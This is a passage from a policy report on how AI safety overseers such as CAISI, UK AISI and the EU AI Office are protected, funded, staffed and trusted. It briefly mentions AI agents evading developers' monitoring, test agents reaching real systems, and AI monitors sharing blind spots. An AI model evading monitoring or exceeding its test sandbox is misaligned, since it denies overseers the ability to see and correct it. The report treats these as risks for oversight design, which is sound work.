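The ruling badly weakens the case for a commission like the one ControlAI proposes, with staggered terms and a near-equal split between the parties. A president can now fire the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, even though the Court did not strike down party limits. A standalone regulator might still have a clearer mission than a unit in Commerce, but its leaders would be nearly as easy to dismiss.

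A body that only tests models and reports what it finds might be treated differently. The Court accepted that some federal offices carry no executive power, and said that its rule need not cover an agency that has none. Congress could therefore try giving the head of a testing institute a fixed term and protection from removal, while an official who can be dismissed decides what to do about the findings. The government would probably argue that running a federal testing programme is executive work, and it is uncertain whether the courts would agree.

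Congress could also put the testers in the legislative branch, where the Government Accountability Office already sits. The president cannot remove the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give such an official power to execute the law, so an evaluator there could publish a warning but could not stop a release.

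A regulator in the executive branch can still have several weaker protections. The Senate can insist on confirming the director, which makes it harder to install a more pliable successor, although the president can still dismiss the director. A budget fixed for several years, or funded by fees, stops politicians from cutting the regulator's money in the next budget over an unwelcome finding. Most of the staff would be civil servants, whom a president cannot ordinarily fire over policy.

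That last protection is now less certain. The Court did not say whether presidents can directly remove "inferior officers", who work under an agency head, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the Court's reasoning may affect civil-service protections too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees, though that would depend on later cases.

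The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorums and supermajority votes, neither of which depends on removal protection. Their effect on AI safety would depend on what happens when the agency cannot act. If a five-member commission needs four votes for any decision and the president fires two members, the remaining three cannot decide anything. Models that need the commission's approval would then stay unreleased, but if developers may release models unless the commission objects, it could not stop them.

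Courts can also review an agency's decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company could challenge an order to withdraw its model, and a judge could cancel the order if the agency had ignored the evidence or given no sensible reason. Challenging an agency for doing nothing is much harder. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

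Judicial review therefore protects developers from a president who wants to punish them better than it protects the public from a president who wants to help developers. An approval rule would partly correct this, because clearing a model would be a formal decision with written reasons. Someone harmed by the decision would still have to sue, and the evaluators' report would have to be in the record.

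### Whether insulation improves performance

The best-known evidence is political scientist David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007). The Pendleton Act of 1883 began replacing political patronage in the American civil service with hiring on merit, on the premise that this would make government work better. Lewis tested that premise with the White House programme grades that Carrigan later used to study mixed missions. The budget office marked each programme out of 100 for its purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half.

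Programmes in bureaus run by political appointees got systematically lower grades than those in bureaus run by career managers. The appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers, including management jobs outside government. But career managers had worked longer in their bureau and stayed longer in the post, and these were the advantages associated with better grades.

The grades have the same weaknesses as in Carrigan's study. Presidents also do not assign appointees at random, and may send them to programmes that are already in trouble or that they want to change. Good management is not the same as accurate judgement, and no programme in the data involved anything like testing a frontier model.

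Lewis's findings are also hard to use in defense of removal protection because he compared appointees with career managers, and the FTC's commissioners were appointees too, though with longer terms and more security. His results support putting experienced insiders in charge and keeping them there. Congress can still encourage that after *Slaughter*, for example by requiring CAISI's director to have spent several years evaluating AI models.

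Politics can also drive out experts below the leadership. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) used the personnel records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. It found that presidential elections increased departures among senior career staff, particularly at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. This happened while *Humphrey's Executor* was still law, so removal protection for a few commissioners did not prevent it. The records do not show whether anyone put pressure on the people who left, and some may have waited for an election before retiring.

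Gibson Dunn expects agencies' policies to swing more sharply between administrations after *Slaughter*. That would be a problem for an AI overseer even if each new director were competent. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials do not bother to become experts if they expect to lose their jobs or influence soon.

### What happened at CAISI in 2026

CAISI had a troubled year, and most of the trouble came before the Court ruled. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says the White House acted after discovering that he had worked at Anthropic. A recent Anthropic employee would have a real conflict of interest in judging the company and its rivals, but conflict rules normally deal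 with that before someone takes the job.

Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted CAISI, which had been told to stop publishing its model evaluations. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security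 flaws.

Publication resumed in part. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, rated the Chinese model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July.

Between those two reports, Fall resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports in an August letter to the department that the White House had ousted both directors. He also complained that CAISI was still refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. The public evidence does not show which account of Fall's departure is right.

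Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. In July, officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but they do not appear to have named one by early December.

Raman may not have full control of the centre either. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made.

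CAISI's experts had little say over the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, and they might have more if they worked from an office in the White House. That is some reason to put them there, but they would also find it harder to contradict the officials working beside them.

By late November the centre was publishing guidance again. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much a model improves what a person can do. NIST says the comment period runs until 22 February 2027. It has also published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. So CAISI can again publish its methods and its views of Chinese models. But it does not appear to have published an assessment of a new American frontier model since June, and those are the assessments a government might most want to withhold.

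Traditional removal protection would not have helped Burns, because no statute created his job. It would not have kept the reports public either, because officials stopped publication by giving an instruction and did not need to fire anyone. A legal duty to publish would have been more useful. Congress could require a summary of each evaluation to be published within 30 days, let officials withhold dangerous details, and make a named official explain any longer delay to Congress.

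### The case for political control

Many people would object to shielding an AI overseer from elected leaders. Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, delay useful medical research and help a foreign rival, while releasing it could get people killed. Evaluators can estimate those risks, but they have no special authority to decide which ones the country should accept. Voters can punish a president for a bad decision, but most could not name any of the FTC's commissioners.

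Roberts made the general version of this argument, quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also doubted that insulated agencies are independent, since an agency that does not answer to the president often becomes more obedient to Congress. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, Caruso (2026) complains that protected officials could set policy and bring cases against people with no meaningful check on their power.

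Insulation can also protect officials who make honest mistakes. A commissioner who proved to be a poor judge of AI models in the first year of a seven-year term could stay for six more, because poor judgement is not obviously neglect or malfeasance. Six years is a long time in a field where the tests change every few months.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, replied that Congress had created such commissions so that people with technical knowledge would make nonpartisan decisions. Voters also judge a president on dozens of issues at once, so they have little control over any one decision about AI.

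Accountability to voters is a much stronger reason for elected officials to control the decision to release or block a model than to control the evaluators' findings. Voters cannot judge a president who released a dangerous model if the president can also suppress the evaluators' report that it was dangerous. An elected government can keep the final decision while the law protects the evaluators' right to state what they found.

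### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI has hardly any formal independence. No statute establishes it, and ministers could close it or change its work without asking Parliament. But its staff are civil servants, who by law must be hired on merit, so ministers cannot simply replace them with political allies. Jade Leung, who works at the institute, also advises the prime minister, which gives the institute influence but ties it closely to the government of the day.

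UK AISI's openness, even about its own testing accident, depends on habit and ministers' goodwill. The institute has not yet faced a government determined to suppress a finding.

The EU AI Office is not an independent agency either, because it is part of the European Commission. Of the three bodies, though, it has the firmest legal protection from national politicians. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French or German minister cannot legally order the office to spare a local company. Commissioners themselves can still influence the office, and the Commission also wants to strengthen Europe's technology industry. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

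### Whether a private board would be more independent

Supporters of an industry-funded body say that *Slaughter* strengthens their case, because a president cannot fire people who do not work for the government. This is true of the engineers who would run the tests. The White House could not have dismissed Collin Burns after four days if he had worked for a private body, and a private board could publish any finding that was not classified.

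But courts may treat a body as part of the government even if Congress calls it private. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, as a private non-profit corporation whose members the SEC appoints. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated those members as government officers and struck down part of their removal protection. The more say the government has in choosing an AI board's members, the more likely courts are to treat them as officers too. A board chosen by developers would be freer from the president but more dependent on the companies it judges.

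Officials whom the president can dismiss would also control the board's most important decisions. In Thomas's plan, the supervising agency approves the rules and decides whether to suspend a released model. Courts may require this kind of control. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

A president who wanted a model released could therefore leave the board alone and tell the agency to ignore it. Requiring the agency to answer the board's findings publicly and in writing, as has been suggested for CAISI's findings, would make that politically riskier.

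## Whether government can hire the people and see inside the companies

A right to publish findings is useful only if the overseer has skilled staff and can see enough of the companies' work to find something.

### Budgets in Washington, London and Brussels

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated the cost of the centre's work in May. Congress supplied $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Congress had also given the centre $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its regular budget has not grown.

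UK AISI says its funding is £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. Transformer reports that UK AISI's total staff is more than three times the size of CAISI's.

Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree. In mid-2025 the Federation of American Scientists put CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's, but it compared $10 million a year with the £100 million that Britain provided to start its institute, which was not a yearly budget. Transformer put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's by comparing £66 million with $15 million, which is a better guide to what each body could spend in 2026. But the American loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the ratio is probably closer to nine to one until Congress passes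 a new budget.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That figure looks too high. Britain spends £66 million on it, which is 0.005 percent of its roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $350 million.

The EU AI Office is harder to compare. The European Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, innovation and other parts of the AI Act. The number who can test a frontier model is certainly much smaller.

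CAISI's next budget is unsettled. The president asked for $27 million for 2027. The House Science Committee's bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. According to FedScoop, Jay Obernolte withdrew his amendment for $100 million because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need, but Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a bill with $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no separate figure for CAISI. A stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

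### What specialists earn

The top salary on the normal US civil service scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, about a fifth of the $1 million that Thomas gives as the going rate for a good AI engineer. IFP wants CAISI to use special scales for senior scientists, but those went up to only about $226,000, which would narrow the gap slightly and still leave it at more than $750,000.

British pay is no better. UK AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 (about $193,000 at the top). Pay therefore can't explain why UK AISI has built a stronger public record than CAISI. The British institute has also had far more computing power, steadier political support and money for many more posts. The EU AI Office has hired many of its specialists on contract grades that usually pay less than €100,000, though these staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income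 tax.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that government needs to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Short tours make the pay cut easier to accept, but the agency has to train replacements more often. If 32 evaluators each stay for two years, 16 leave every year. If each replacement needs three months to learn the job, the agency loses four person-years annually, an eighth of its capacity.

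### The $84 million estimate

IFP went through the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations, and compared its staffing figures with those of bodies such as UK AISI. It concluded that a limited CAISI would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The limited version would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but would have little time for industry or foreign governments.

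The larger budget includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, and $13.7 million to run the tests and monitor the field. Another $10.2 million pays for sharing findings, international standards and work with industry, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million covers leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. IFP assumes an average cost of about $350,000 per technical employee, which is the $195,200 salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs.

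Some of these assumptions keep the budget estimate low. IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, so the people who build them can later switch to running them. Benchmarks for frontier models have not lasted nearly that long, so CAISI would probably have to keep paying for new ones. IFP's list of core risks covers weapons, hacking, Chinese propaganda and backdoors, but omits alignment failures, which are harder to test for. The estimate is also for an adviser, whereas a regulator that could block a model would need lawyers and inspectors as well.

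The Federation of American Scientists gives a wider range of $67 million to $155 million a year for the enlarged CAISI it proposes, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It adds $155 million to $275 million in start-up costs because it wants the centre to have its own high-security computers.

### Which tests need public employees

A government could hire fewer specialists if private auditors did some of the work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper, compared how nine industries divide auditing between government and private firms. The industries included nuclear power (its cyber security), aircraft, medical software and company accounts. From these cases they drew a three-step method for assigning an audit:

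1. Decide how critical it is. An audit is critical if the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, if claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor will see sensitive information.
2. Work out who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence and capacity fit those answers.

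Stein and colleagues conclude that officials, or experts they appoint, should directly test frontier AI models for critical risks when the testing requires deep access to the model. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance, most of its security and its scores on standard benchmarks. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have a private verifier hired by the developer assess safeguards against catastrophic risks too.

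Stein and colleagues based their method on how industries divide the work in practice. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether those divisions prevent accidents. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they judged public concern about an industry by counting Google News search results.

They then estimated how many auditors the US government would need. The calculation, given in a longer version of the study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), divides each regulator's audit staff by the revenue of the industry it oversees and applies the ratio to an American AI industry then worth $25 billion a year.

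| Industry | Audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear cyber security | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a body directly involved in auditing would need hundreds of people. Their highest estimate deserves little weight because it is based on a ratio of 36 officials to a market of only about $540 million. Revenue is also a poor guide to the workload. If AI revenue quadrupled while the same five companies built the frontier models, the formula would give four times as many auditors. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call their figures rough.

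### A calculation from the number of releases

Another way to estimate staffing is to start from the tests. Suppose developers release 24 frontier models or major updates a year, and the overseer examines each for five risks (say, hacking, biology, chemistry, deception and loss of control). If examining a model for one risk takes 12 person-weeks, the total is 24 × 5 × 12 = 1,440 person-weeks a year. With employees working 44 weeks a year, the overseer needs about 33 people, who cost about $11.5 million at $350,000 each.

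That is more than three-quarters of CAISI's $15 million. The remaining $3.5 million, which has to cover building tests and renting computers, is a seventh of what IFP would spend on developing tests and standards.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the higher-pay rows below, specialists earn $1 million and other costs per person stay at about $155,000.

| Assumptions | Staff | Cost per year |
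| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 33 | $11.5 million |
| Releases double to 48 | 65 | $23 million |
| Pay rises to $1 million | 33 | $38 million |
| Releases double and pay rises | 65 | $76 million |
| Each risk takes 48 person-weeks | 131 | $46 million |

The last row may be the most realistic. Stein and colleagues assume that a demanding audit can need up to a dozen people for a single threat, which comes to 48 person-weeks if they work for four weeks. Their more detailed estimates, from early 2024, are that some kinds of adversarial test need 10 to 100 people for a month when the stakes are high. CAISI could not pay for audits on this scale under any budget now before Congress. UK AISI could, but only by spending about half its budget on them.

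Yearly totals also don't show how many evaluators are needed at the busiest times. In the starting case, evaluating one model takes 60 person-weeks, so finishing within 30 days requires 14 people working on nothing else. An agency with 33 evaluators could examine two models at once but not three.

### Agreements, documents and people on site

More staff would not help an overseer that sees only the finished model. Voluntary agreements can let it see much more, and UK AISI's agreements include access to developers' methods as well as their models. But a company can stop cooperating, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's tests.

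A legal power to demand documents solves that problem. The EU AI Office has one, and the Federation of American Scientists suggested that the White House consider whether an American body needs subpoena power like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Stein and colleagues found that regulators of nuclear cyber security, medical devices and aircraft can demand information at any time, while regulators of accounting and of the power grid's cyber security generally need a suspicion first. Requiring suspicion would be a bad rule for frontier AI because outsiders seldom have grounds to suspect anything.

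The power to demand documents also has limits. Officials must know what to ask for, and a company can hand over only what it has recorded. If an AI agent evaded its developer's monitoring and nobody noticed, a demand for every report of evasion would not uncover the incident.

A government evaluator working inside an AI company could look at the raw logs and ask the engineers what has been going wrong. The draft SAFE AI Act would station evaluators inside companies, and similar arrangements have existed in nuclear power and banking for decades.

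### Do resident inspectors see more?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. The plant's owner must give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors generally must leave a plant after seven years so that they don't become too attached to it.

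Even so, inspectors can fail to understand what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that years of acid corrosion had eaten a large hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Government Accountability Office found that the commission's inspectors had known about acid deposits and rust but had not understood their significance, and that the commission had considered the plant well run.

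Banking offers better evidence that close supervision matters. In 1983, a federal supervisor of savings banks moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move, and examinations in the district fell sharply. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, by the economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, found that savings banks there took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. The move had nothing to do with how risky the banks already were, so it comes close to an experiment. However, it shows the effect of fewer examinations, which is not quite the same as the effect of having no permanent examiners on site.

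Government examiners who work inside a company can also come to sympathize with it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks they worked in, partly because they depended on the banks' goodwill for information. One person told him that capture set in within three weeks. Beim relied on interviews inside one institution, so his report shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

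These cases suggest that an AI overseer should keep small resident teams at the developers, rotate them often and have them answer to colleagues elsewhere. Three people at each of five developers would cost about $5.3 million a year at IFP's rate. The residents could look for training problems and read the logs of internal agents, while a separate team at headquarters tested the models and made the recommendation. Rotating residents every two years would suit an industry that changes much faster than nuclear power, although each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

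Much of what officials would inspect at an AI company is on its computers, so they could also read its logs from a secure government office. This would keep them apart from the company's staff and culture, but they would miss the casual conversations in which a worried engineer mentions a problem that nobody has written down.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

When a regulator lacks staff, it can ask the company's own employees to do its checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some of a manufacturer's engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and the agency could never hire enough people like them. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and a few dozen FAA officials oversaw them.

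The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move the tail surface up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. It still relied on a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not know about the change, and the agency agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

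The House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about problems with the MAX and had not told the agency. These employees owed a duty to the regulator, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA had every legal power it needed, including the power to refuse to approve the aircraft, but it did not know about one late change. An AI developer could make the same kind of change by giving an agent wider access to the company's computers after evaluators had finished. An overseer that relied on a developer's tests would therefore need a rule that any large increase in a model's powers or permissions reopens the assessment, and enough staff to repeat some of the tests without warning.

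Thomas proposes that each developer appoint safety officers to sign off evaluations, and that the industry body license them. The officers would sit on a joint committee with direct access to the industry body's board. A licence that officers could take to another employer would make it easier to refuse to sign than it was at Boeing. But there are only about five frontier developers, and an officer who had embarrassed one might struggle to get hired by the others. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with them. Both rules would suit AI.

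### People who move between government and the companies

The two institutes already depend on former employees of the companies they test. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led model alignment at OpenAI. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, ran OpenAI's governance team. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A rule against hiring from industry would have excluded some of the best staff at both institutes.

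Secondments, in which someone works for government temporarily before returning to their employer, are riskier. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits as well as ordinary jobs. IFP also suggests using a federal scheme that lets universities and some non-profits lend staff to the government. The home institution can keep paying them, which avoids the civil service pay limit. An engineer on loan from an AI developer would have a stake in every verdict, because even a test of a rival affects the market. Such engineers could help build tests but shouldn't judge the results.

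The usual worry about officials moving to industry is that they will go easy on a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of this at the US patent office in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and much of the leniency extended to other firms they might have wanted to join. It was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, a sign that they were worse.

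Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 cases about misleading accounts. Those who later joined law firms that defend such cases had generally enforced the law more aggressively. Tough enforcement seems to have shown prospective employers their skill. The study found signs of leniency in one smaller group, the lawyers based in Washington.

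Which study fits AI better probably depends on the evaluator's job. A developer would want to hire someone who had broken its safeguards, so evaluators who search for faults have good reason to find them. An official who decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable is closer to a patent examiner, because a generous decision pleases the company and nobody can easily prove it wrong.

Waiting periods should reflect this difference. Barring every evaluator from the industry for a year after they leave could cost each of them about $1 million and deter many applicants. Congress could apply the waiting period only to officials who decide on releases, and pay them during it. Paying three departing officials $1 million each would cost $3 million a year, which an agency with an $84 million budget could afford but one with $15 million could not.

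### How far AI tools can stretch a small staff

AI models can do some of an evaluator's work. IFP notes that evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether the model solved a task properly or failed because the question was faulty. Another model could read those pages overnight and flag the suspicious passages. AI tools can also build practice networks, try thousands of ways to get past a safeguard, and draft reports.

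The reduction in staff depends on how much of the work the tools can take over. Suppose they do half of the 12 person-weeks of work on each risk ten times faster. The total falls to 6.6 person-weeks (6 + 0.6), and the overseer in the starting case needs 18 people instead of 33. Even if the tools took no time, the other half would need 16 people. They would do the work where a mistake is most serious, such as choosing the tests and deciding what a result means.

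Relying on AI also carries a risk of shared blind spots, because the best tool for examining a frontier model may be another model from the same developer. If both learned that a certain shortcut is acceptable, the one reading the other's logs may not flag it. An overseer should use models from several developers, and plant known faults in the logs to measure how many each model catches. It would also need its own secure computers, because it could not send classified material or a rival's unreleased model through a company's ordinary service.

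Developers can use the same AI tools to release models faster. If AI cut the work on each risk to 6.6 person-weeks but releases doubled, the overseer would need 36 people, three more than it started with.

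## How reputation makes a verdict count

An overseer with good staff and full access still has to convince people who cannot repeat its tests. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and two institutes with identical legal powers each flag 80 percent of the dangerous ones. The first also flags 5 percent of the safe models, and the second flags 40 percent of them. Out of 1,000 models, each institute would flag 80 dangerous ones, but the first would also flag 45 safe ones and the second 360. The first institute's warnings would therefore be right 64 percent of the time, compared with only 18 percent for the second.

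A minister who knew these figures would take the first institute's warnings much more seriously. But nobody knows a real agency's error rates that precisely, so ministers, developers and judges rely on its organisational reputation, which is what outside audiences believe about its competence, honesty and purpose. If they think an excellent institute is careless, it will have about as much influence as one that is.

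### How the FDA gained its authority

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, is the fullest account of how a regulator earns this kind of belief. Carpenter argues that reputation and power reinforce each other. People defer to the FDA partly because it can keep a drug off the market, and Congress gave it that power partly because people trusted it.

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a poisonous ingredient of antifreeze. FDA officials, who had wanted stronger powers for years, flew around the country with reporters to seize the remaining bottles. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, newspapers first played the story down as a problem among Black patients in the South. That changed when the agriculture secretary distributed photographs of a six-year-old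 white girl who had died. In 1938 Congress required companies to convince the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The thalidomide case made the FDA famous. In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell the sedative, which regulators had already approved in Canada and 20 other countries, according to Clarke in *50 Years Ago*. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer it had recently hired. She expected clinical data but found anecdotes. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes how a company executive pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits, while she kept asking for better evidence. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 cases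 in Germany and 17 in the United States, where some patients had taken the drug in trials.

Kelsey's judgement strengthened the FDA only after the public heard about it. In the summer of 1962, a bill to reform drug regulation was failing in Congress. According to a former FDA official's review of Carpenter's book in the magazine Asterisk, a Senate subcommittee that wanted the bill passed leaked Kelsey's story to The Washington Post, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and by October Congress had passed a law that let the FDA demand proof that drugs work and regulate research on patients.

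The FDA had earned the praise, but its allies also chose when it would come. An agency's reputation can therefore be better or worse than its competence warrants. The Asterisk reviewer considers the rapid authorisation of COVID vaccines one of the FDA's triumphs, yet one of the sharpest falls in the agency's reputation came straight afterwards.

### How companies learned to anticipate the FDA

In an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter distinguished three kinds of power. Directive power is the ability to order a company to do something, such as change how it runs a factory. Gatekeeping power comes from being able to veto a new drug. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods that everyone in the field uses. For instance, the FDA helped make three-phase trials the normal way to test a drug, and regulators around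 the world copied them.

This changed the position of doctors as well as companies. From 1905 the American Medical Association had run a council that gave a seal of approval to drugs it considered safe and effective. The seal had no legal force, but government regulators often relied on the council's work. After 1938, large controlled studies replaced doctors' testimonials as the accepted evidence, and the association eventually gave up the seal.

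Misjudging the FDA's expectations hurt companies. In 1982 the biotechnology firm Genentech did not ask the agency whether the outcomes it planned to measure in a trial would be acceptable, and was stunned when the FDA rejected the product. Five years later, Genentech lost a quarter of its stock-market value overnight after only a suggestion that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about another of its drugs. Firms responded by putting "regulatory affairs" departments at the centre of their organisations. Carpenter says they also abandon promising drugs midway through testing when they expect the FDA to refuse them.

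That last effect is hard to measure. Carpenter warns in *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium* that most claims about it lack a proper comparison. A company may drop a drug after an FDA decision for its own reasons, and nobody can see what it would have done without the decision.

An AI overseer that developers respected could have a similar influence on their work. If developers expected it to check whether agents evade monitoring, they would have a reason to check first, while the problem was still easy to fix. As Carpenter and Ezell pointed out, a company that will soon need another approval has good reason to behave well. An advisory institute might even gain conceptual power without a statute. If all developers adopted NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift, NIST would have shaped what counts as evidence in disputes over whether a model helps someone make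 a weapon.

But a regulator can gain legal power while its reputation falls. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. The scandal over Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, broke during those years. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, points out in *Drug Kingpin* (2010) that Congress expanded the agency's powers during that decade, letting it dictate drug labels and require trials after approval. A scandal can persuade politicians both that a regulator has failed and that it needs more power. An AI overseer might gain a veto in the same way and then find that nobody trusts its decisions.

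### The four parts of a reputation

In *Reputation and Public Administration* (2012), Carpenter and George Krause divide an agency's reputation into performance, morality, technical skill and correct procedure. An AI overseer could gain or lose a reputation for each one separately.

| Part | What people ask | How an AI overseer might gain it | How it might lose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Does it get things right? | It warns that a safeguard will fail, and outsiders break the safeguard a week after release | It clears a model that criminals then use to shut down hospitals |
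| Morality | Is it honest, humane and free of improper influence? | It promptly discloses an accident in its own tests | Its director clears a model and joins the developer a month later |
| Technical skill | Does it have the knowledge and methods to get things right? | It finds a flaw that the developer's own testers missed | It reports that a model cannot do something, and a student gets it to do so the next day |
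| Procedure | Does it follow the accepted rules of law and science? | It tests rival models under the same published conditions | It skips a required test to meet a deadline |

The same event can improve one part of a body's reputation and damage another. When UK AISI disclosed that agents had reached real systems during its tests, it showed honesty but also gave critics a reason to question its technical skill.

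Different audiences also care about different parts of an agency's reputation. A judge reviewing an order to withdraw a model will look closely at procedure, while the developer's engineers will want to know whether the evaluators understood the model. In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer accused the FDA of indifference to dying patients. Carpenter thinks this attack on the FDA's moral reputation changed its behaviour far more than economists' long-standing complaint that American drug approvals were slow.

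A regulator can also lose its authority abroad. China and the European Union had long relied on American certification, but after the second 737 MAX crash they grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

### Blame and caution

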